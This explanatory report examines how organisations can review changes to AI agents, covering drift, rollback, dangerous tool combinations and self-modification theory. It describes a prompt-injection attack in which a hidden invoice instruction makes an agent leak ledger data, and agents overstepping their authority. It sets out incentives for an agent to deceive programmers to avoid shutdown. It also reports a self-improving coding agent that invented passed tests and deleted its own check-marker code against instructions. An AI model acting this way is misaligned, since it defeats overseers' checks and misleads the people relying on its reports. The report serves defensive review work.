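Behavioural drift is a change in how an agent acts over time. Unlike configuration drift, it can happen even when no file has changed, for example because a conversation has grown very long. Quadri's software checks for one form of it by comparing an agent's oversight setting with its record of use. It would flag an agent that is set to share control with a person but runs alone 90% of the time.

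*ContextEcho* (2026) found that models from ten organisations drifted away from the helpful-assistant manner of expression they had learned in training during long coding sessions. Compaction, which shortens a session's history to save space, did not reliably reverse the drift. Inserting a single exchange restored the usual manner, but it also seems to make models more compliant in general. The comparison between models relies on one representative session, with two others as a check, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

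Whether an agent stays within its authority matters more to someone approving it. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) examined this by running each of a set of multi-step tasks four times. Among tasks where an agent overstepped at least once, it did so in about 83–86% of runs on average. Most of these lapses were therefore repeatable, so an organisation could look for them before deployment with a fixed set of test tasks. The study covered lapses within single tasks, so it is not evidence that agents get worse over weeks of use.

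*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) projects that long-term drift would reduce agents' task success from 87.3% to 50.6%. All 847 workflows were simulated, so these figures depend on the model's assumptions and are not measurements. The proposed monitoring method may still be useful. It treats an agent's first 20 interactions as a baseline and compares later ones on twelve measures, such as which tools the agent chooses and how often people have to correct it. Someone would have to judge whether a change is a problem, because the accounts agent should behave differently at the end of the tax year.

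A narrower check can be easier to interpret. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), one set of instructions required an agent's code to revalidate users' logins, and the researchers checked this by searching the code for the necessary command. The accounts department could similarly count the payments its agent drafted without first checking the ledger.

### What rollback leaves behind

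Quadri's product rolls an agent back by creating a new version that copies an earlier one, so the history still shows what happened in between. Restoring the configuration is usually easier than the rest of a rollback.

Suppose the department lets the accounts agent use "send message" for a month, then removes the tool because the agent told one customer what another owed. During that month, the agent saved a script that prepares reminders for the tool to send. The script is now useless, and the agent may look for another way to send the reminders. Its notes also refer to the tool, so it may assume that a reminder went out when it didn't. The messages it sent are still in the customers' inboxes. The law firm Bristows warns that many of an agent's actions can't be undone, because the email has gone or the account has changed by the time a person reviews them.

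Deleting a month of memory would remove the references to the tool and the record of the agent's other work. If the agent relies on its notes to know which payments it has drafted, it might draft them again. Traugott and Brown could leave users' data out of a server's baseline because it was separate from the configuration, but an agent's note can be both a record of past work and an instruction for next time. The department can reduce this problem by recording payments in the ledger, which a rollback of the agent doesn't change.

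Undoing one change may also leave the agent in a state that nobody has tested. If it gained the invoice skill, then the messaging tool, then a script, removing only the messaging tool leaves the skill and the script in a new combination. Restoring the whole baseline avoids this but also discards useful changes. Either way, the agent should not perform the rollback itself, because it would depend on the harness it was replacing. Traugott and Brown describe the same circular dependency in Cfengine, where an upgrade could fail if the old program tried to read the new configuration file.

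Good records make the cleanup easier. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) proposes recording which skills were active in each run, as well as which were installed. With a similar record for tools, the department could find every run that used "send message" and check the resulting notes, scripts and messages. Many agents keep poor records. Dutta and Moharir scored their 13 agents on whether investigators could reconstruct an incident. The coding agents did best, but averaged only 34.6 out of 100.

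### An experiment with checked upgrades

Because rollback is incomplete, it is better to catch a bad change before it takes effect. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested this on a simulated robot arm with separate software modules for grasping, aligning and placing objects. Over six rounds, they produced new versions of the modules, some deliberately faulty. They compared a frozen system, which kept its original modules, with naive upgrading, which installed every new version immediately, and with checked upgrading.

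The checks covered four questions:

- Can the rest of the system still call the new version?
- Do the existing rules cover everything it can do?
- Does it behave acceptably?
- Can the system recover if it fails?

The new version ran first in a sandbox and then in shadow mode, where it received the same inputs as the current version but did not control the arm. If it passed, the system activated it, monitored it and could restore the previous version. These are the averages for the final round, over 15 runs:

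| Outcome | Frozen | Naive upgrading | Checked upgrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Policy violations | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

Checked upgrading prevented every unsafe activation, but it also seems to have lost most of the improvement from upgrading. Naive upgrading raised the task completion rate by 7.4 percentage points over the frozen system, while checked upgrading raised it by only 1.9 points. Qin and colleagues write that their method preserves most of the benefit of upgrading, but these averages don't support that claim. The results varied widely between runs, and the gap between naive and checked upgrading was not statistically significant (p = 0.094), so it is unclear how much of the improvement checking loses.

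In a separate screening test, the initial checks blocked 18 of 24 faulty versions and accepted all 18 good ones. The six faulty versions that passed were borderline cases, which the researchers say later stages caught. Shadow mode caught problems that the sandbox had missed, and these made up 40% of all problems found before activation.

The researchers also disturbed the arm's sensors, timing and surroundings after an upgrade to test whether the system could roll back. Rollback succeeded only about 80% of the time, even though the simulator can restore an earlier state instantly. A real arm might be holding something when it has to roll back. The researchers recalculated the results from recorded runs and estimated that success would fall to 58.3% without the recovery check. Before admitting the "send message" tool, the accounts department could apply the same check by asking what would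 remain after the tool was removed.

A simulation lets researchers plant known faults and try the same upgrades under each policy, so they can count exactly what the checks miss. This experiment is good evidence that the checks can stop the kinds of fault they were designed for. It is much weaker evidence about unexpected faults, because the researchers built the faulty versions around the same four questions. The 60% figure also does not estimate the danger of ordinary upgrades, because naive upgrading installs every candidate, and more than half of the candidates in the screening test were deliberately faulty.

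The accounts department could try shadow mode without a simulator. The new version of the agent would draft payments that nobody releases, and a clerk would compare them with the current version's drafts. The department would have to give the new version a separate copy of the agent's memory and keep its "send message" tool switched off.

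## Why tools have to be reviewed in combination

The accounts department could test the vendor's "send message" tool on its own for a month and find nothing wrong. The danger comes from combining it with tools the agent already has, one of which brings in text from strangers and another of which opens the ledger. A reviewer who checks each tool separately can therefore approve every one and still end up with an unsafe agent.

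### The lethal trifecta

The best-known dangerous combination is the "lethal trifecta". The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has all of the following:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which text or images that an attacker controls could reach the model
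- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out

The attack works because a language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens and can't reliably tell its operator's instructions from instructions hidden in a document. Willison named this weakness prompt injection. Suppose a stranger emails the accounts department an invoice with an instruction in small print to look up every customer who owes money and message the list to a certain address. The agent reads the invoice, opens the ledger and sends the list, and each tool works as described.

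When researchers report an attack like this on a finished product, the supplier usually fixes it by blocking the route by which data leaves. Willison points out that people who combine tools from several suppliers, as MCP encourages them to do, can't count on such a fix. These routes are also easy to overlook, because data can leave in the address of an image that a tool loads or a link that the user clicks. Sometimes a single tool is enough for an attack, as with GitHub's MCP server, which could read public issues that anyone can file, read private code, and publish changes where an attacker would see them.

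The accounts agent's tools look like this:

| Tool | Untrusted content | Private data | Way to send data out or change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the mailbox | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read the ledger | Some, in suppliers' payment references | Yes | No |
| Run Python | Only what the agent passes to it | Only what the agent passes to it | Can save files, but has no network access |
| Draft payments | No | No | Yes, but a clerk must release each payment |
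| "Send message" | No | No | Yes |

Before the vendor's change, the agent had access to private data and untrusted content but could not send anything out without supervision. The new tool lets it do so. The mailbox and the new tool would be enough to leak the department's correspondence, since the mailbox contains both private mail and text from strangers. Leaking the ledger on a stranger's instructions requires the mailbox, the ledger and the new tool.

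### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

If a task needs all three within a single session, the agent must not act autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or another reliable method must validate them.

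Property C is wider than Willison's condition because it includes changing state, such as deleting a file or making a payment. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed this, since the trifecta covers only stolen data. But he objected in a later update to the post that an agent with A and C can do harm even without private data. For example, an attacker could tell it to delete a public website. Meta also warns that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges.

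Under this rule, the accounts agent was close to the limit from the start. It reads strangers' mail (A) and the ledger (B), and drafting payments is a step towards changing state (C). This is acceptable only because the clerk supervises the payments by releasing them. Two of the changes considered so far would therefore break the rule. The "send message" tool would add an action that nobody supervises, and the edit to the approval settings would remove supervision from an action the agent can already take.

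Meta offers a remedy for each property in a similar case, an assistant that reads and answers email. The accounts department could limit the agent to mail from trusted senders, keep it away from the ledger, or restrict where its messages go. Restricting messages is probably the most practical. The department could limit "send message" to addresses it has already approved, or have a clerk check each message, as happens with payments.

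The phrase "within a session" is a weak point for agents that keep files. Meta treats a new session as a clean start because the model's context window, the text it is working from, is empty. But the accounts agent saves notes and scripts, so it could copy a stranger's instruction into its notes on Monday, then read those notes on Tuesday in a session where it can use the ledger and send messages. A reviewer should therefore treat stored files as untrusted if the agent wrote them after reading untrusted text.

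Filters for malicious instructions have a poor record, though reliable ones would make much of this work unnecessary. Willison's November post describes an October 2025 paper, *The Attacker Moves Second*, whose 14 authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The researchers attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, adapting their methods to each one. In the original evaluations, almost no attacks had succeeded against most of these defences, but the researchers got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Human attackers in an online competition defeated all 12.

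### How quickly the combinations grow

An agent with *n* tools has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of tools and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples. Adding one more tool creates *n* new pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)/2 new triples:

| Tool added | New pairs | New triples | Time to review the triples at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 4 | 6 | 30 minutes |
| Forty-first | 40 | 780 | 65 hours |

Checking tools in pairs would not be enough, because the ledger attack needs three. Reviewers also cannot assume that a supplier has checked its own tools together. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) describes an automated scan of 10,121 MCP servers with 90,200 tools, about nine per server. The scan looked for chains in which one tool uses another's output or relies on something the other has changed. Such chains were common, and the resulting vulnerabilities often came from combining ordinary tools, not from a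 coding error in one of them. The scan analyzed each server separately, so it would not find chains that link tools from different suppliers.

Labels reduce the work considerably. If a reviewer marks each tool with the properties it has, as in the table of the accounts agent's tools, a program can check whether the agent's whole set now includes all three. The reviewer then only has to label the forty-first tool, instead of making 780 separate judgements. However, the program will find only the combinations that someone has thought to prohibit.

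*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) formalises this approach. Let *A* be an agent's set of capabilities, and let *F* be the outcomes that the organisation forbids. A composition rule specifies which capabilities together make another possible. The closure of *A*, written cl(*A*), is everything the agent can eventually reach, and is found by applying the rules until nothing new appears. The agent is safe if cl(*A*) contains nothing in *F*.

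For the accounts agent, one rule would be {mailbox, ledger, send message} → {ledger leaked}. The sets {mailbox, ledger} and {send message} are each safe, but their union is not. Spera's proof uses a smaller example, in which two capabilities together produce a forbidden third. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is simple, but it shows that approving parts separately cannot guarantee that the whole is safe.

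In this model, every subset of a safe set is safe, so removing a tool never lets an agent reach something new, although the agent may still behave in ways that nobody has tested. There is also a finite list of minimal unsafe sets, each of which becomes safe if any one member is removed. Once an organisation has this list, it can check whether a proposed set of tools contains any entry in full. Compiling the list can take a very long time for a large system, but Spera suggests doing it once, in advance.

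A vendor's new tool won't be on a list compiled before it existed. Someone has to work out what it can do in combination with the other tools, which is the hard part of the review, and the mathematics doesn't help with it. Spera also found that 42.6% of 900 recorded agent runs included a step that needed several capabilities at once. These were ordinary tasks from public benchmarks, so the figure shows that joint dependencies are common but not how many are dangerous. Spera has a provisional patent on the method and works for Minerva CQ, a company that sells AI systems.

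Offering the agent fewer tools at a time also reduces the number of combinations. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats every tool an agent can see as temporary authority, and withholds dangerous tools until the task requires them and someone has authorised them. An agent with 41 tools has 10,660 triples, but if it sees only five tools during a task, it has just ten triples available.

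### Why no general test for leaks exists

Labels and rules deal with a fixed set of tools. The problem becomes much harder when the agent can also create things and pass permissions to them. Computer scientists studied this in the 1970s, when many people had begun to share computers.

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes a computer's permissions as a table called an access matrix. Each row is a subject, such as a user or a running program, and each column is an object, such as a file. Subjects also have columns, because one subject can have rights over another. Each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object, such as "read" or "own". Commands change the table. A command first tests whether certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, a command might let a file's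 owner give someone else the right to read it.

A right leaks when a command puts it into a cell that didn't contain it before. Leaks are often intended, as when a user shares a file. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from the current table, could leak a particular right. Harrison and colleagues proved that this question is undecidable in general, which means no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system.

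They proved it by showing that an access matrix can imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells and a head that moves along it, reading and rewriting one symbol at a time. The imitation works as follows:

1. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
2. A subject has a right over itself that stands for the symbol in its cell.
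3. The subject under the head has one more right over itself, which stands for the machine's current state.
4. Each of the machine's rules becomes a command that tests for a state and a symbol, deletes them, and adds the new ones.
5. If the head moves past the last cell in use, a command creates a new subject to extend the tape.

The right that stands for the machine's final state appears in the table only if the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can predict this for every Turing machine, so no algorithm can predict every leak.

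Harrison and colleagues stress that the theorem does not stop people from proving particular systems safe, and that designers should look for restricted kinds of system where a general test exists. Tripunitara and Li's later paper, *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, corrects two errors elsewhere in the original paper, but the undecidability result stands.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) reaches a similar result for AI agents. It describes an agent that runs one program and then, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent will do harm means predicting whether the first program will finish, and no algorithm can do that for every program. A list of approved tools doesn't solve the problem if it includes a tool that runs code, because the agent can pass the dangerous program to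 that tool as data. Real agents have limited time and memory, so the question is answerable in principle if the definition of danger has similar limits, but the calculation can still be impractically large.

A reviewer can't predict what every program the accounts agent runs with its Python tool will do, but can still rely on the lack of network access to stop those programs from sending the ledger out directly.

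### Restrictions that make leaks predictable

Later researchers looked for restrictions that would make the safety question decidable. Bishop, in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, summarises much of this work. The main results, including those from 1976, are:

| Restriction on the system | Can an algorithm decide whether a right can leak? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Commands cannot create anything | Yes, but it may take impractically long |
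| Each command performs only one operation | Yes, but it may take impractically long if the commands vary |
| Commands cannot delete anything, and may test for two rights | No |
| Commands cannot delete anything, and test for only one right | Yes |
| Creation is acyclic and attenuating | Yes |
| Take-grant rules | Yes, quickly |

Attenuating means that a new subject never has more rights than the subject that created it. Acyclic means that if a subject of one type can create a subject of another type, neither the new subject nor its descendants can create a subject of the original type. A restriction can make the question decidable without making it quick to answer. Sandhu (1992), in *The typed access matrix model*, found that acyclic systems without deletion could still take impractically long to check, but that a version limited to three parameters per command could be checked efficiently.

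Take-grant systems have the most encouraging result. They represent permissions as a graph, with arrows from each subject to the things it has rights over. A subject with the "take" right over something can acquire any right that thing has, and a subject with the "grant" right can pass its own rights to that thing. Subjects can also create new things and give up rights. A right can therefore spread only along a suitable chain of take and grant arrows, and an algorithm can look for one. Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976) announced in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security* that the time this takes grows only in proportion to the size of the graph. This holds even if subjects can create any number of new things, because a new thing starts out connected only to its creator and can't join parts of the graph that were not already connected.

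An organisation can make reviews manageable by limiting how its agent creates and passes on access rights. The accounts department could let the agent save any number of scripts, as long as they run with no more access than the agent has. The department could also stop scripts from installing plugins, adding servers or starting new agents, and let only people change credentials and approval settings. The agent's access would then stay fixed between reviews unless an outsider, such as the vendor, changed it.

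These restrictions apply to rights, but information can move without any transfer of rights. Bishop gives the example of someone showing a document to a person who has no right to read it. Suppose the accounts agent can write to a shared folder, and the sales department's agent can read that folder and send email. The accounts agent could put ledger entries in the folder and the sales agent could email them outside the company, without either agent gaining a right. A reviewer therefore needs a map of where data can flow as well as a list of permissions. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping the two as separate graphs and consulting both before each tool call.

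### When an approved update upsets another system

Combinations can also fail without an attacker or any new access. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a European think tank on regulation, describes an imaginary hospital with four AI systems from different suppliers:

- System A estimates the risk of an operation for each patient.
- System B recommends doses of anaesthetic, and is more cautious with patients that A rates as high-risk.
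- System C watches for patients who deteriorate after surgery. It needs stronger signs before it raises an alarm for patients that A rates as low-risk, so that staff don't face constant false alarms.
- System D helps to allocate beds, partly on the basis of C's predictions.

A's supplier recalibrates A on a larger, more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The update falls within a plan the supplier declared in advance, so on its own it would probably not need a fresh assessment under EU law. But the suppliers of B and C validated their systems on A's old scores. If A now gives some patients lower scores, C may raise the alarm later for them, even though nobody has changed C. C's errors could then affect D's advice about beds.

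The same thing could happen in the accounts department if the vendor updated the ledger tool to return amounts in pence instead of pounds. The agent's saved reconciliation script might then read every ledger entry as a hundred times its real value. A check for the lethal trifecta would miss this, because no tool has gained a new property. To catch it, the department needs a record of which components use each other's output, so that it knows to rerun the script's tests when the ledger tool changes.

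### Checking sequences of actions as they happen

An organisation could watch for dangerous combinations while the agent works instead of predicting them, as Kaptein and colleagues propose in their paper on runtime governance. Ordinary access control allows or forbids an action regardless of what came before. Reading a database and sending an email are each harmless, but an external email sent after a database read may leak data. Under the proposal, a policy engine outside the agent examines each proposed action together with the agent's identity, the steps it has already taken and the current state of the organisation. Each policy uses this information to calculate the probability of a violation.

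For the accounts agent, a policy could require a clerk's approval for any external message once the agent has read the ledger. The department could then keep the "send message" tool without letting the agent send ledger data out unchecked. The policy could also cover a chat or file-sharing tool that someone adds later, so nobody would have to review each new pair or triple of tools in advance.

A policy engine doesn't remove the need to review tool changes, because it relies on labels that describe what each tool does. If nobody has labelled "send message" as external communication, the policy will not apply to it. The engine could block every unlabelled tool, but then someone would have to review each one before the agent could use it. A label can also become wrong when a supplier changes the code behind a tool. An agent-written function that sends email directly, as in Kaptein and colleagues'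 example, would bypass a policy that checks only calls to the official email tool.

The engine can evaluate only the steps it has access to, and a saved script may run many steps that appear as a single call to Python. The engine would also miss the instruction that the agent copied into its notes on Monday unless it tracked where the notes came from. Kaptein and colleagues recognise a similar problem when agents work together, and argue that the engine must have access to all of the agents' actions.

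Policies can also be too strict. The accounts agent reads the ledger in nearly every session, so the clerk would have to approve almost every message. Kaptein and colleagues warn that people who face too many requests may approve them without thinking carefully. They also warn that blocking one route can push an agent towards another that nobody anticipated. For instance, the accounts agent might put the customer's balance in the reference field of a drafted payment.

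The proposal is also untested, and it can't catch every harmful combination, since the change from pounds to pence involves no forbidden sequence of actions. But it does change what a reviewer has to do. For "send message", the reviewer would label the tool as external communication, confirm that the policy engine can inspect every message, and check that no script or other tool can send one by a different route.

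## Self-modification in alignment theory and in experiments

A reviewer who checks whether the accounts agent could send messages by another route would also want to know whether the agent has a reason to look for one. Since the early 2000s, researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, have asked the broader question of which changes an agent would make if it could change any part of itself. Self-modification here means any change an agent makes to its own tools, instructions, code, settings or model weights.

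Most of the theory concerns idealised agents that maximise a utility function, a rule that scores each outcome by how good it is. A language-model agent has no explicit utility function, so the theorems don't directly predict what it will do. They are useful because they define exactly which conditions an agent must meet for self-modification to be harmless. Experiments since 2025 suggest that real agents often don't meet them.

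### Changing only after a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a machine that may rewrite any part of its own program, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It starts with one program that deals with the outside world, perhaps badly, and another that searches for proofs. The machine then works as follows:

1. The proof searcher generates a candidate program that would rewrite some or all of the machine's code.
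2. It looks for a proof that running the candidate now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code alone.
3. If it finds a proof, the machine runs the candidate, which may replace even the proof searcher.

If the machine leaves its code alone, it keeps searching, so the proof has to account for every better rewrite the machine might find later. Schmidhuber uses this to prove that each accepted rewrite is optimal in the sense that making it now is worth more than waiting for an alternative.

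The theorem assumes that someone can state the utility function formally and that the machine's axioms are consistent. The axioms must also describe its hardware, its initial code and any known facts about its environment. Even then, the machine must skip some useful rewrites because it cannot prove that they are useful. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and limits on time and memory prevent the machine from finding many other proofs. The theorem also takes the utility function as given, so a machine with a badly chosen goal would become steadily better at pursuing it.

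Schmidhuber applies the same rule to goals and to equipment. The machine may change its utility function only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. It may also add hardware, so given a hard problem and a lifetime of 100 years, it might spend the first ten building a faster computer. Such a machine would acquire equipment much more readily than it would change its goals, because a faster computer often serves the old goal well and a new goal rarely does.

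### Protecting goals and acquiring resources

Omohundro (2007) reached a similar conclusion without a formal model. In *The Basic AI Drives*, he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies unless their designers counteract them. Such systems will try to improve themselves, avoid being harmed and acquire resources. Almost all of them will also protect their utility functions from modification and the systems that measure utility from corruption.

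An agent that aims to get invoices paid on time has a reason to keep that aim and to seek access to more systems. It will get fewer invoices paid on time if someone changes its aim, and probably more if it gains that access. This assumes that the agent has a stable goal, can foresee the effects of its actions and acts roughly as a rational economic agent would. Omohundro argued that self-improving systems would come to act in roughly this way, but allowed for exceptional systems that aim to change their own utility functions. The argument does not include an estimate of how strong these tendencies would be in any particular system.

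*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) considers an agent that modifies itself only if this strictly increases the value it expects, and proves that such an agent will never choose to change its utility function. The proof relies heavily on the requirement for a strict increase, which settles every tie in favour of staying the same.

### When a rational agent keeps its goals

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) removed that requirement and found that the answer depends on how the agent evaluates the future. At each step in their model, an agent chooses both an ordinary action and the policy or utility function it will use from then on. A policy is a rule that specifies an action for every situation.

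Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves. Its reward depends on winning, but a bug lets it type a command that sets its own utility to the maximum whatever happens on the board. Suppose that it earns an average of 0.6 per move by playing well and 0.1 once it stops caring about the game, and that each later move counts for 90% of the one before. Three kinds of agent would value the command differently:

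| Agent | How it evaluates the future | Value of keeping its goal | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever utility function it will have at the time | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present utility function, assuming that it will go on choosing as it does now | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By its present utility function, allowing for how its choices would change | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent types the command. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent refuses because its future self would play worse chess. The numbers are illustrative, but Everitt and colleagues prove that the pattern holds generally. They show that every optimal policy for a realistic agent makes only harmless modifications, whereas the earlier proof showed only that at least one such policy exists.

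The theorem for realistic agents has demanding assumptions. The agent must start with an optimal policy and know what every available modification would do. Neither its utility function nor its predictions about the environment may depend on the modifications it has made. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent actually reaches.

Even if all this holds, two problems remain. A realistic agent will protect a mistaken goal as firmly as a correct one, so it will resist designers who try to fix the mistake. Everitt and colleagues also point out that their result covers the utility function but not the information that goes into it. A realistic chess agent would not change its goal, but it might alter the chess program to report wins that never happened.

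### Trusting a successor

An agent that rewrites itself has to trust the version it becomes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who studied this problem in 2013, required an agent to be able to trust its successor without predicting every decision the successor will make (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, *Understanding Trust*, 2025). Building a more capable successor would have little point if its designer had to work out all of its decisions in advance.

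Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered agents that reason by logical proof. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes the simplest case, in which all of the agents share the same axioms, and trusting a successor means proving that whatever it concludes will be true. The difficulty, known as the Löbian obstacle, arises like this:

1. An agent takes an action only if it can prove from its axioms that the action is safe.
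2. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms.
3. It can't foresee the successor's actions, so it needs a general proof that any action its axioms prove safe really is safe.
4. By Löb's theorem, a formal system of this kind can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements that it can already prove.
5. The agent therefore cannot give the general proof, and cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as well as it does.

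It could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

The obstacle depends on Löb's theorem, which Stuart Armstrong observed does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski and colleagues used this observation to sketch some positive results. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in. If such an agent chooses its whole policy at once, it never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that outcomes depend on its outward behaviour and not on how it reasons. If it chooses each action separately, which is more realistic, the proof also requires the assumption that its choices fit together well. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and try to replace it with weaker ones.

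Reviewers of a new version of the accounts agent can't foresee all its decisions either. They rely on tests, which give evidence about the agent's behaviour but not proof.

### Agents that accept correction

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) looks for an agent that, unlike Everitt's realistic agent, would not resist its designers. The paper calls an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. The agent should also tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and should preserve the programmers' ability to correct it. The last condition extends to anything the agent builds, so it may create new agents only if they are corrigible too.

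Soares and colleagues studied a small version of the problem. An agent acts, its programmers then either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. If they don't press the button, the agent pursues its ordinary goal. If they do, it receives a fixed utility, *c*, for shutting down. The model assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, knows how its actions affect the chance of a press, and has a correct description of what shutting down involves. They concede that the last assumption is unrealistic.

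Suppose ordinary work is worth 10 and there is a 20% chance the programmers will press the button. Deceiving them would reduce the value of the work to 9 and the chance of a press to 5%. Provoking them would also reduce the value to 9, but raise the chance to 50%.

| First action | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Work normally | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2*c* = 8 + 0.2*c* |
| Deceive the programmers | 0.95 × 9 + 0.05*c* = 8.55 + 0.05*c* |
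| Provoke the programmers | 0.5 × 9 + 0.5*c* = 4.5 + 0.5*c* |

The agent does better by deceiving its programmers than by working normally if *c* is below about 3.7, and better by provoking them if *c* is above about 11.7. Setting *c* to 10 makes shutdown worth exactly as much as ordinary work, so the agent has no reason to influence the decision. Soares and colleagues prove that thresholds like these exist whenever the agent can deceive or provoke its programmers.

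But an agent that doesn't care whether anyone presses the shutdown button also has no reason to keep the button working. None of the proposals Soares and colleagues examined met all five of their requirements, which include shutting down on command and building only agents that also obey shutdown commands. Researchers still use these requirements to define corrigibility, as Nayebi (2026) did in January.

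The requirement about building other agents also applies to tools. If the harness let the accounts agent schedule its reconciliation script to run overnight, a clerk who paused the agent might leave the script running.

### Whether acquiring tools deserves the same concern as changing goals

The theorists worried most about changes to an agent's goals, whereas deployed agents mostly change their tools. There is an argument for treating the two alike:

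1. A change to an agent's goals is serious because it can affect everything the agent does afterwards, and because the agent may then resist correction.
2. An agent's behaviour depends on what it can reach and what information it receives, as well as on its goals.
3. A lasting change in its tools can therefore have equally wide effects, and can also make the agent harder to correct.
4. Agents have a reason to acquire tools even if nobody asks them to, because more access helps with almost any goal.
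5. Changes that are equally far-reaching, equally hard to correct and at least as likely deserve equal concern.
6. Acquiring a tool therefore deserves the same concern as changing a goal.

The fourth premise comes from Omohundro's argument about resources, and Schmidhuber's example of the faster computer supports it.

An obvious objection is that tools don't change an agent's goals. Better tools help an agent achieve good goals, and if its goals are bad, the reviewer should fix those instead. The theorem about realistic agents seems to support this, since such an agent keeps judging everything by its original utility function however much it modifies itself. Reviewing a new currency converter as if it changed the agent's goals would also waste reviewers' time.

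An agent's behaviour can go wrong even if its goals stay the same, because tools can change its feedback, its oversight and its later updates.

Feedback is the information that the agent, or the people assessing it, use to judge how well it is doing. The chess agent that falsifies the results keeps its goal but still defeats the purpose of the game. If the accounts agent's script marked doubtful entries as matched, the department's records would show an improvement that hadn't happened. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only changes to the utility function.

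Oversight is whatever lets people notice a problem and intervene. The edit to the approval settings would take the decision away from the clerk without changing the agent's goal. A scheduled script could keep running after someone paused the agent.

Later updates are a problem because one accepted change can alter how the agent accepts others. An unsafe repair skill affects only the tasks that use it, but Gong and colleagues point out that removing security checks from the procedure for admitting skills can affect many later updates.

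The objection is also weaker for language-model agents, because their goals and tools are not fully separate, as they are in the theorems. An agent's aims come partly from the text it reads, and a skill consists largely of text. A line in the invoice skill that tells the agent not to check regular suppliers changes its priorities directly.

So the argument holds for tools that affect feedback, oversight or later updates, and for skills that tell the agent what to prioritise. It doesn't hold for every tool. The fifth premise doesn't apply to a currency converter, for example, which is neither far-reaching nor hard to remove. But reviewers can't always rely on a tool's description to tell the difference, because it may not show the tool's effect on feedback or oversight, as happened in an experiment with a self-improving coding agent.

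### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Nobody knows how to prove that a new search tool, for example, will help a particular language model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. Their system started with one coding agent that had two tools, a command line and a basic file editor. It then ran 80 rounds, each with these steps:

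1. The system chooses a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own tests, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code.
3. The system tests the resulting agent on ten programming problems, then on more if it does well.
4. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive.

The underlying language model stayed the same, so the improvements came from changes to the software around it. The best agent solved 50.0% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20.0% for the original. On Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

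Two comparisons help to explain the gains. Progress soon levelled off when the original agent wrote every modification, so that improvements in coding could not help with further modifications. When the system kept only the latest working agent instead of an archive, one bad change could hold back everything after it. The improvements also worked with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19.0% of problems with the original code and 59.5% with the evolved code. The improvements included a file editor that could show selected lines and replace specific text, and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best, either of which might look routine in a change log.

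The tampering occurred in a second experiment. The model sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as ordinary text without running the tool, and in one case it invented a full set of passed tests. Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 150 rounds to see whether it could fix this, scoring each agent from 0 to 2 on three tasks. To detect invented results, the agent's code recorded special markers whenever a tool ran. A separate program then searched the model's own text for these markers, whose presence there would show that the model was imitating a tool call.

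One agent legitimately scored 1.67. Its successive modifications included better records of tool use and a step that removed invented results from the output. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by deleting the code that recorded the markers, despite an instruction not to change the markers. This left the checking program with nothing to find, but the problem remained unsolved.

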